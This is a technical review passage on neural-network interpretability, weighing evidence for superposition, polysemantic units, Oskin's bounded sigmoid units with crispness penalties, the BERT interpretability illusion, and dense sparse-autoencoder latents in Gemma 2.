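A more recent test also casts doubt on the interpretability scores. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who tested autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network uses a latent's direction, and random directions can outnumber the dimensions without limit. Better evidence would come from changing one latent at a time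 and correctly predicting the effect on the model. To support superposition, more latents would have to pass this test than the layer has dimensions.

### The output matrix

Each row of the unembedding matrix belongs to a known token, so researchers at least have a list of candidate features there. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats tokens as features and examines four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row was zero, so every token had a direction. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, although the measurements were too noisy to fit with a line.

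These two findings are weaker evidence than they seem. For $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared cosine can never be lower than

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For GPT-2 Small's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, this is 0.00128. Random directions would give $1/768$, or 0.00130, so a matrix of random numbers would also have non-zero rows and an average close to $1/m$. A vocabulary larger than the width forces the directions to overlap, whatever the model learns.

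The way the loss changes with a model's width $m$ is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained toy models in which the $i$-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and used weight decay to control how many features the models stored. With little superposition, most of the loss came from missing features and fell as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. With strong superposition, it came from interference between features and fell as about $1/m$, as long as $\alpha$ was below roughly 1.5. Token frequencies in real text have an $\alpha$ close to 1, so widening a language model should have almost no benefit if superposition is weak, but should reduce the loss as about $1/m$ if it is strong.

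In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which fits strong superposition much better than weak superposition. But Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts $1/m$, in which many parameters do the same job and their independent errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and depth separately reduces the loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The features measured are also all tokens, so the results can't show whether non-lexical features are in superposition.

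### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank". In that case it detects a single feature, the word form, and we don't need superposition to explain why it fires for both. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much of the overlap between neurons is due to shared word forms.

They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which human annotators have marked the sense of each word, and selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They then formed four kinds of sentence pair:

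| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as lender in both | "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they compared the activations of the feed-forward neurons at the target word. The nine models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA 2, with 70 billion. In every model, pairs that shared only the word were more similar on average than pairs that shared only the meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared the meaning. The gap also appeared when they tested three of the models on Wikipedia sentences.

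Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the result as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{same word and meaning} - \text{neither}}$$

Suppose sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $s$. If the two effects add, as they nearly did in these models, then $R = (w-s)/(w+s)$, and the word's share of the total is $(1+R)/2$. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average $R$ was 0.45, so the word's average share was almost three quarters.

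Much of this overlap comes from the input, because the same token starts with the same embedding in both sentences. GPT-2's embeddings alone give an $R$ of 0.71. $R$ is slightly higher in the first layer and lower in all later layers, as one would expect if the network starts from the word and gradually works out its sense. In nearly every layer, fewer than 1% of neurons sharply distinguished two senses. But a classifier using randomly chosen neurons identified the right sense 69% of the time, so weaker information about meaning is spread more widely.

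Ait Hou and Hwa also removed much of the effect. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 of those directions, less than 1% of the space, reduced the gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 and from 0.097 to 0.033 in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 reversed the gap in both models. However, the small size of this subspace is partly expected, since 62 difference vectors can span at most 62 directions. Removing the directions that separate words from their synonyms should also make synonyms look more alike.

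Larger sparse autoencoders didn't solve the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and a GPT-2 dictionary with 128,000 latents did little better than one with 32,000. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret such latents as detectors of word form, but their main example responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it could hardly identify any particular word. It looks more like a dense feature whose meaning has little to do with word senses.

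The study leaves most polysemantic neurons unexplained. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound, and they don't deny that superposition exists. Shared word forms can't explain why a neuron that responds to "prime factors" fires on unrelated phrases.

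The result matters for Oskin's claim because Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order of similarities in the outputs of attention heads, in every layer of every model they tested this way. The heads' output at a word's position therefore depends partly on the word itself. So attention output isn't purely non-lexical, though this doesn't mean that a few tokens could express all of it.

### Features with more than one dimension

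Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions assumes that each feature takes up one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) questions this part of the linear representation hypothesis, but not the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of representations. Multi-dimensional features are still compatible with superposition, because two planes can be non-orthogonal, just as two lines can.

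Allowing features to have more than one dimension changes how many features we count, and so whether we find superposition. For example, seven weekdays arranged in a circle take up two dimensions. If each day is a separate feature, the model represents 3.5 features per dimension, but if the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, there is no superposition.

One way to decide whether the days of the week are one feature or several is to test how a model represents two days at once. On an evenly spaced circle, the sum of Monday and Thursday is a short vector pointing between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the plane can't hold both days separately. If the circle contains only one day at a time, and the model calculates with the angle, it makes sense to call the circle one feature. If the model can recover several days from the same activation, it must store them in some other way, and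 counting each day as its own feature becomes more reasonable.

### Could each coordinate be a register?

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) proposes a more radical alternative. It treats each coordinate of the residual stream as an independent register, whose sign carries the content and whose size carries the model's confidence. In this view, a feature such as "animal" is a set of coordinates with a particular pattern of plus and minus signs, which can be found without training an autoencoder.

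Nalagatla ran every vocabulary token on its own through four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 175 categories, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to find which coordinates had a typical sign, then scored any other token by the share of those signs it matched. A category member scored higher than a non-member in about 98% of comparisons, and a trained linear probe was less than two percentage points better. The sign of one coordinate gave almost no information about the sign of another, on average less than 0.006 bits out of a possible 1. When Nalagatla reversed a feature's signs while the model was running, the logits of the matching tokens typically fell by 5 to 24.

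These results suggest that people can read many categories without a learned dictionary. They are weaker evidence about superposition, which Nalagatla doesn't claim to refute. In the smallest Qwen model, a feature involves about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates, so it is a distributed direction in the ordinary sense. Two features share about 35% of their coordinates, as two random sets of that size would. If their signs on the shared coordinates match only by chance, the cosine between the two directions is typically about 0.02, the same as for random directions in this space. Reversing a single coordinate had no effect on the model, and an effect appeared only when Nalagatla reversed about 200 to 500 of them. This is hard to reconcile with each coordinate having its own meaning.

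Counting matching signs would probably work even if the axes were arbitrary. On a random axis, two vectors at an angle $\theta$ have the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/180°$. Perpendicular vectors therefore share about half their signs, and vectors 60 degrees apart share about two thirds. Over 2,560 axes, chance typically changes these fractions by only one percentage point, so the number of matching signs gives a good estimate of the angle.

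The near-independence of the coordinates doesn't rule out superposition either. One of Nalagatla's toy models stored 22 features in 20 dimensions, yet averaged only 0.005 bits between pairs of signs, about as low as in the real models. The number of features found is also inconclusive. Without using labels, Nalagatla found 1,500 features in each language model, fewer than its number of dimensions.

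Nalagatla argues that a model doesn't need to pack features into overlapping directions, because 2,560 coordinates allow about $10^{1220}$ sign patterns. But a pattern is useful only if the model can combine it with others, and two features conflict when they need opposite signs on the same coordinate. Overlapping directions can also hold many features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if features are sparse enough, one layer can store exponentially many relative to its number of neurons, in a form the next layer can easily read.

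A random rotation of the coordinates would be a fair test of the register idea. If the original coordinates are special, reading signs should work clearly worse after the rotation. If it works equally well, the features are ordinary directions. Nalagatla's comparison with untrained models doesn't test this, because it shows that training creates the categories but not that training aligns them with the axes.

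### Testing for interference

Accidental sharing is harder to distinguish from superposition, because features use the same neurons in both cases. If a model is retrained from different random weights and the same pairs of features share neurons each time, accident is unlikely. Overlaps recurred in this way in toy models with strongly correlated inputs. Finding different pairs wouldn't be evidence against superposition, because independent features in superposition can also overlap differently in each network.

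Widening the layer is another option. If features land on neurons at random, doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron. With 1,000 features, it takes about half a million neurons to bring that number below one. Sharing caused by too few dimensions should disappear at a much smaller width, once every feature worth storing can have its own dimension. But real text has so many rare features that a language model may never be wide enough.

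The most direct test would be to measure interference. If two features overlap, strengthening one should change the readout of the other by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Perpendicular features should show no such effect, even if they are not aligned with individual neurons. A researcher who tried only linear probes could miss the superposition and conclude that neither feature was properly represented. For an antipodal pair of independent on-off features, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, no matter how rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 99% if each feature is active 1% of the time.

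## How can a unit be crisp and still have several meanings?

Consider a unit that computes $v = \sigma(w \cdot x - 6)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid that Oskin uses to keep values between 0 and 1. Suppose its weight vector $w$ overlaps two unrelated feature directions, so that a passage about insurance fraud adds 12 to $w \cdot x$ and a cricket report adds 10. The unit then gives these outputs:

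| Text | $w \cdot x - 6$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject | −6 | 0.002 |
| Insurance fraud | 6 | 0.998 |
| Cricket | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 16 | 1.000 |

The unit is crisp because its output is close to 0 or 1 in every case, and polysemantic because it turns on for two unrelated subjects. Doubling the weights and offset makes it crisper, with outputs above 0.999 for either subject, but it still responds to both.

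### Oskin's bounded units

The models that Oskin describes as legible by construction contain many units of this kind. Each model has 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few percentage points between designs may be due to chance.

The construction began in the feed-forward layer. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, replaced some of the usual neurons with pairs of bounded operands:

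$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x)$$

Each pair produces two outputs, $A \cdot B$ and $A \cdot (1-B)$. The first is high when A and B are both high ("A and B"), and the second is high when A is high and B is low ("A but not B"). If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72.

Oskin then applied the same idea to attention in two designs. The simpler one passes each value channel through a sigmoid, $v = \sigma(W_V x)$, and changes nothing else. The other builds the value from $A \cdot B$ and $A \cdot (1-B)$. Both leave the output projection $W_O$ unconstrained, because an earlier design that tied each head's output to the vocabulary had collapsed into constants.

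A crisp value doesn't stay crisp, because the head then averages values over the tokens it attends to. If half its attention falls on a token with a value of 1 and the rest on tokens with a value of 0, the average is 0.5, just as it would be if every token had a value of 0.5. Oskin's reading of a channel therefore applies to single tokens, before this averaging.

A sigmoid alone doesn't make values crisp, since they can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Oskin adds two penalties to the training loss:

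$$\lambda_s \sum |v| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_c \sum v(1-v)$$

The first penalty, for sparsity, pushes every value towards 0. The second, for crispness, is largest at 0.5 and pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The sparsity penalty is effective only because the sigmoid bounds the values. Without that bound, the model could halve every value and double $W_O$, which would halve the penalty without changing what the head writes.

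To judge the result, Oskin runs about 25,000 tokens of held-out text through the model and calls a channel "selective" if its variance across tokens is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. A channel with less variance counts as constant, and one that varies enough but has too few values near 0 or 1 counts as fuzzy.

With the sparsity penalty alone, 44–62% of the value channels were selective, depending on the design, compared with 38–62% across all the combinations of penalties that Oskin tried. The fraction rose with depth and reached 70–95% in the deeper half of the network. Most of the models scored close to a conventional model on language benchmarks. The main exception was the design that put a plain sigmoid on every value. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 146–210,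 compared with 109 for the conventional model.

The selective fraction can mislead even as a measure of crispness. In the designs that multiply operands, Oskin applied the test to the product, which can count as crisp when neither operand is: 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, which is within 0.1 of zero. With the sparsity penalty alone, only about a third of the operand values were crisp, yet 60–62% of the channels passed. Adding the crispness penalty made the operands much crisper but lowered the selective fraction.

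### How a crispness penalty produces dead units

In a later model, the crispness penalty badly damaged the units it was meant to sharpen. Oskin applied it to the feed-forward operands of a model built entirely from $A \cdot B$ and $A \cdot (1-B)$ units. Only 2% of the operands ended up selective, and most stayed near 0 or near 1 regardless of the input. LAMBADA perplexity was 240, compared with 153 for the same model without the penalty on these operands.

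A short calculation explains how this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $v$ over many tokens. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so $\mathbb{E}[v^2] = \text{var}(v) + \mu^2$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[v^2] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}(v)$$

A perfect detector that is fully on for half the tokens and fully off for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A dead unit, which is always off, has a mean and a variance of 0, so its penalty is also 0.

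For a fixed mean, more variance lowers the penalty, because variance enters the identity with a minus sign. Oskin's name for the penalty, "variance-minimizer", therefore isn't quite right. The danger is that moving the mean to 0 or 1 lowers the penalty just as well. Suppose a unit's value is 0.3 on 95% of tokens and 0.7 on the other 5%. The penalty pushes the first group down and the second up, with equal force per token. But all the tokens share the unit's offset, and the larger group has 19 times as much influence on it. Training therefore lowers the offset, which also lowers the smaller group's values. Once they drop below 0.5, the penalty pushes them down as well, and only the language-modelling loss can still hold them up.

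Recovery is slow because a saturated sigmoid is almost flat. Its slope is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 at the midpoint but about 0.001 when $v$ is 0.001. Units that multiply two operands are especially vulnerable, since $A \cdot B$ is high only when $A$ and $B$ are both high. In the attention experiments, applying both penalties to such units left fewer than 1% of the operand values above 0.9.

Oskin's repair is a third penalty, called a variance floor, that applies to any channel whose variance is below the threshold of the selectivity test:

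$$\lambda_{\text{ctx}} \;\text{mean}_c\; \text{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{var}_c}{0.003}\right)$$

A constant channel incurs the full penalty and a channel with a variance of 0.003 or more incurs none. The floor has to be in place from the first training step, since it prevents units from dying much better than it revives them. It improved every measure, including accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar:

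| | Crispness penalty alone | With variance floor |
|---|---|---|
| Selective feed-forward operands | 2% | 25% |
| Selective attention operands | 20% | 45% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 240 | 144 |
| BLiMP accuracy | 78.2% | 81.9% |

The most legible model also learns, for each feed-forward unit, how to blend the set operation with an ordinary GELU. In this model, 78% of the feed-forward operands and 50% of the attention value channels were selective. Only about a fifth of the feed-forward units were nearly pure set operations, with the set operation making up more than 90% of the blend.

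These percentages are also unstable. Most crisp channels have a variance only a few times the threshold, and Oskin reports that the count can shift by tens of points between checkpoints while average crispness hardly changes. The crispness penalty and the variance floor train the model to have the two properties the test measures, so a high selective fraction shows that this training worked but isn't independent evidence that the units are easy to understand.

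### What the selectivity test leaves out

The test doesn't depend on which tokens turn a unit on. If fraud and cricket each appear on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, the unit in the opening example has a variance of 0.019 and is crisp on every token, so it passes easily. A unit for a single feature that appears on 2% of tokens would get almost the same figures. Shuffling the unit's values at random among the tokens would destroy any meaning the unit had, but it wouldn't change the test result.

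For rare features, the test even favours polysemantic units. A unit that is always fully on or off has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which it is on, so it must be on for at least 0.3% of tokens to pass. A perfect detector of a feature that appears once in a thousand tokens would therefore count as constant, while a unit that mixed five such features would be on for about 0.5% of tokens and count as selective. The variance floor has the same bias, because a unit that responds to one rare feature could avoid the penalty by responding to a few others. Oskin doesn't test whether this happens in training.

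To find out what the channels respond to, Oskin lists the tokens on which each is most active. These are some of the selective channels in layer 6:

| Most active tokens | Oskin's reading |
|---|---|
| body, mind, love, point, idea | abstract concept |
| Health, military, generals, philosophy | domain or topic |
| businesses, taxes, concerns, business | economy |
| everyone, her, users, politicians | people or plural |
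| semicolon, closing bracket, line break, full stop | clause boundary |
| regardless, going, the, not | polysemantic |

Oskin estimates that about half of the channels "read cleanly" and the rest are polysemantic. Some of the clean readings are generous. "Her" isn't plural, and it is hard to name one topic that covers health, generals and philosophy. The channels may still track something real, but a list of four or five tokens can fit many labels.

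Oskin describes the remaining channels as crisp but "globally polysemantic", and argues that the construction still makes interpretation easier because the operation is known and people only have to work out what the operands mean. How much this helps depends on the operands. If $A$ responds to cats and cars, and $B$ to cars and clocks, then $A \cdot B$ turns on for cars and for the rare text that mentions a cat and a clock together, so the product has a clearer meaning than either operand. But if $A$ responds to two features and $B$ to two different ones, $A \cdot B$ turns on for any of four pairs of features.

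A unit's operation can also be less informative than its name suggests. In the original feed-forward model, which had no crispness penalty, Oskin found fewer than ten units that clearly used both operands and had a readable meaning, almost all of them in the first layer. One of the clearest units separated frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words such as "Nintendo". In deeper layers, B mostly stayed near 0.5, so "A and B" and "A but not B" were both roughly half of A.

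Another example shows how coarse operand labels can be. In Oskin's end-to-end model, a unit that promotes superlatives computes $A \cdot (1-B)$, and Oskin labels both A and B as detectors of determiners, words such as "the" and "my". If A and B were identical, the output would be $A(1-A)$, which is never above 0.25 and is close to zero whenever A is crisp. The unit's useful output must therefore come from a difference between A and B that their shared label omits.

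### Meaning within a region

A polysemantic unit can still have a clear meaning on a particular input. If a prompt is about cricket and not fraud, it is fairly obvious why the unit in the opening example is active. The theory behind this kind of reading comes from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022).

A ReLU neuron is on at one side of a boundary in its input space and off at the other. Two neurons whose boundaries cross divide a plane into four regions, and a large network divides its input space into an enormous number of regions, called polytopes. Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant. A list of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on identifies the polytope. If two neighbouring polytopes differ in only one neuron, the network usually processes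 inputs from both in much the same way.

Black and colleagues suggest that the basic unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes. A polysemantic direction would then pass through several such groups, each with one meaning. To test this, they clustered activations from GPT-2 Small and the image classifier InceptionV1. Most clusters had a single theme, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering the lists of ones and zeros also produced coherent groups.

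They also predicted that polytope boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Their third prediction was that scaling an activation up or down would change the network's answer where the activation crossed many boundaries. This was only partly successful. Scaling down did cross a dense layer of boundaries, but scaling up often changed the answer where there were few.

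The coherent clusters are limited evidence, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations, so almost any method that groups nearby activations should find common themes. Black and colleagues also found that many directions kept one meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, which suggests that meaning isn't always local. They aren't sure that the approach is worthwhile, because it replaces directions that are valid everywhere with directions that are valid only within a region.

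More importantly for Oskin's units, a region is a property of the whole activation, not of one unit's value. In the opening example, fraud and cricket activations may lie in different regions, and other units may distinguish them. But this unit is close to 1 in both, so a person can tell which meaning applies only by looking at the text or the other units. Oskin cites the polytope view to support reading units one input at a time, and it does support that if the reader also has this context.

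### One neuron, several datasets

A narrow dataset can make a polysemantic unit look monosemantic by including only one of the unit's meanings. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe how this nearly misled them. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early transformer, and looked at which ones most strongly activated individual coordinates of its final layer.

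On questions from Quora, coordinate 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. On novels, it responded most to characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list alone would have suggested a simple meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a coordinate, but in only 14% of randomly chosen groups. Across the four datasets, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

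"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" suggests three reasons why a direction can seem to have one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. The datasets occupy different parts of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences close together in that space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten may resemble one another even if the direction itself means nothing. Some people also find patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 56 patterns per 100 directions, and another found 160.

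Random directions showed patterns in 82% of cases, as often as the coordinates did. This limits what the study implies about neurons, because the coordinates belong to BERT's final output vector, where no activation function gives the axes a privileged role, unlike in Oskin's value channels. The experiment still gives reason for caution about the method, since a list of top examples can look coherent for a direction chosen at random.

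Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning, but most of the patterns they found in one dataset didn't hold in all the others. They divided the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a coordinate's activation, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this held for 23–30% of the pairs of coordinates and words, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of the pairs, though chance would produce almost none.

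*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and argues that they are less prone to the illusion because their effect is tied to that token. Using more varied text is also a precaution, and the paper draws its examples from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples span at least two of these datasets. But the paper concedes that a neuron might activate most strongly in only one kind of text, in which case its top examples could still conceal its behaviour elsewhere.

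### Can the activation level separate the meanings?

A polysemantic neuron may typically activate at a different level for each meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests this idea on four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using texts with known labels such as news topics. For each neuron and topic, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and assigns the topic the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. It then tries to make the model forget a topic by setting neurons to zero only when their activations fall within that topic's range.

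On a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, this lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 78 percentage points on the target category and by only 1.5 points on the others. Setting the same neurons to zero on every input lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target category and 15 on the others. In Llama, most of the side effects remained. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with ranges and by 91 without them. Some of the improvement from using ranges may also come simply from changing fewer activations.

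A range of activations can single out one meaning only if the ranges for different meanings are far apart. Suppose two topics have the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the first mean then contains 93% of the second topic's activations. If the means are three standard deviations apart, it still contains 31%. The researchers report that the most responsive neurons usually had distinct ranges, but the ranges of some neurons overlapped completely, as did many of the ranges in early layers.

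Other work finds more overlap. According to *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), the categories that a neuron responds to aren't confined to separate levels of activation, although the tokens are less mixed at high levels than at low ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports something similar for image models. In a manual inspection of 128 units, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts when all activation levels were included, compared with 31% in an earlier study that looked only at the highest levels.

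Ranges help even less with crisp units. Before the sigmoid, the unit in the opening example has a value of 6 for fraud and 4 for cricket, which are easy to tell apart. Afterwards the values are 0.998 and 0.982, and a crispness penalty pushes them closer still. This squashing makes the unit easy to read as on or off, but it also removes most of the information about which feature turned it on.

It also makes lists of top examples less reliable. Every fraud token in the example ranks above every cricket token, though by less than 0.02, so a list of the ten highest activations would contain only fraud tokens even if half of the tokens that turn the unit on were about cricket. Oskin noticed a related problem, that the most active tokens of many channels were frequent words, and in one analysis listed only tokens on which the channel was decisively on. A random sample of those tokens would be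 more informative than the top of the list.

### From one input to the next

If the unit is on in a passage about fraud, and turns off when someone rewrites the passage to remove the fraud, then fraud turned it on in that passage. This doesn't show that fraud is present whenever the unit is on, because the reader used the passage itself to rule out cricket.

A unit can also be readable without being necessary to the model. In the original feed-forward model, Oskin found that removing a readable unit had almost no effect on predictions. The unit tracked the distinction between function words and content words, and removing the whole direction for that distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Many units evidently carried the same feature. An active unit can therefore be good evidence that the model is using a feature, even if the model could do without that unit.

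Monitoring depends on a unit's label holding for new inputs. Oskin suggests that developers could watch named units while a model runs and raise an alarm when a particular one turns on. Suppose the unit labelled "fraud" turns on for both fraud and cricket, and they test it on business news, where 1% of tokens are about fraud and 0.01% about cricket. When the unit is on, the subject is fraud 99% of the time, so the label looks accurate. They then use the monitor on a sports website, where 0.01% of tokens are about fraud and 2% about cricket. Only about 0.5% of the alarms there are correct, although neither the unit nor its threshold has changed.

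Making the unit crisper wouldn't help here, since it is already almost perfectly crisp on both kinds of text. New kinds of text may also contain a third feature, unseen during testing, that turns the unit on. Oskin leaves monitoring under changed conditions to future work.

Editing has the same weakness, and Oskin's measure of side effects partly conceals it. The edits add a token's vector to a unit's output weights, so the residual stream changes at each position in proportion to the unit's value there. Oskin measures side effects by how much the model's predictions change at positions where the unit is not active. By this measure, edits to the bounded units in layers 6 to 8 had side effects 184 times smaller than those of equally strong edits to ordinary GELU neurons.

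One would expect a large advantage from crispness alone. When the fraud unit is off, its value is about 400 times smaller than when it is on, so editing it has little effect at those positions. But an edit meant to change how the model writes about fraud will change cricket reports almost as much, and none of that damage is counted, because the unit is active there too. When Oskin measured the change over all positions, edits to the bounded units had only about 1.4 times less effect than edits to the GELU neurons. That figure combines intended and unintended changes, so it doesn't show how much an edit damages a unit's other meanings.

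A fairer test would divide the positions where the unit is active into those with the intended feature and those without it, and measure the edit's effect on each group. This requires knowing what else activates the unit, and rare meanings are easy to miss. If 5% of a unit's activity comes from a second feature, a random sample of 30 active tokens has a 21% chance of containing no example of it, and the chance rises to 74% if the share is 1%.

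## What do activations carry that is not about particular words?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders so that each latent is active on few tokens, but some "dense" latents are active on 10–50% of them. A dense latent is unlikely to represent a particular word, since even "the" makes up only about 5% of English text. Dense latents are therefore a natural place to look for the non-lexical content that Oskin describes, provided they reflect something in the language model and aren't just a by-product of training the autoencoder.

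In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Do dense latents come from the model?

The researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. If the training method produced dense latents regardless of its data, the new autoencoder should have had them too, but it had very few. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove the dense latents.

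The dense activity therefore comes from a specific part of the residual stream, but a dense latent does not necessarily match a single feature of the model. Two latents that are often active together can reconstruct a plane using any pair of axes that span it, so training does little to favor the axes that the model uses. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

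Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. A value of 3 activates one latent with strength 3, and a value of −2 activates its opposite with strength 2. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

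Here $e_i$ is the direction with which latent $i$ reads the activation, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. If another latent's two directions are exactly opposite to these, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and autoencoders trained on GPT-2 showed the same tendency.

In the toy model of superposition, an antipodal pair was two features sharing a dimension. Here it may be one feature with a positive and a negative side, so a count of latents would include it twice.

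### What dense latents respond to

Some dense latents track a token's position in the text. Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and compared each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They classed it as a position latent if its absolute rank correlation with any of these distances exceeded 0.4. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occurred at all depths. One paragraph latent was unaffected by newlines that the researchers had inserted only as formatting, so it didn't simply detect the newline character.

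It makes sense for such features to be dense. Predicting a full stop requires tracking how long the sentence has been running, which is relevant at almost every token.

In the early layers, many dense latents distinguish content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from other words. The researchers tested this on 10,000 sentences with labelled parts of speech. They predicted whether a latent was active from whether the token was a content word, and the predictions scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "content word" label is only approximate. In one antipodal pair in layer 2, the first latent responded to content words, but its opposite responded to proper nouns as well as to words such as "the" and "in".

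Another pair of latents mostly reconstructs the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. Nobody has found an interpretable meaning for it. The other dense latents are largely unrelated to even the top five components, so dense latents aren't simply the directions with the most variance.

The last layer contains what Sun and colleagues call alphabet latents, which raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. These latents concern the first letter of the next token, not the current one. Layer 25 had 114 alphabet latents. Of these, 21 were dense, and they made up a fifth of all dense latents in that layer.

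Alphabet latents are dense but closely tied to the vocabulary. A reader who sees that a latent promotes "RI", "rb" and "RS" can immediately guess its function. But the number twenty-two, the earlier example of a concept without a token, comes up only rarely. Dense and non-lexical are therefore different properties, so showing that attention moves dense features would not show that it moves non-lexical ones.

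The mix of dense latents also changes with depth. Their share is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet latents appear. The subspace they span is similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but it differs between these two ranges and changes again near the output. The study's classes together explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The study also examines the residual stream, whereas Oskin's claim is about attention values.

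### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mean something different in each document. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents.

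To test whether the model uses them, the researchers steered it by adding a direction to its activations as it wrote. Each test began with a web text of at least 400 tokens. The researchers noted which passages activated each latent of a pair, then had the model continue the text normally. They then removed the pair's component from the activations, added the direction of one latent at twice the strength it had shown in that text, and had the model write another continuation. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which latent's passages each continuation more closely resembled, or marked it unclear.

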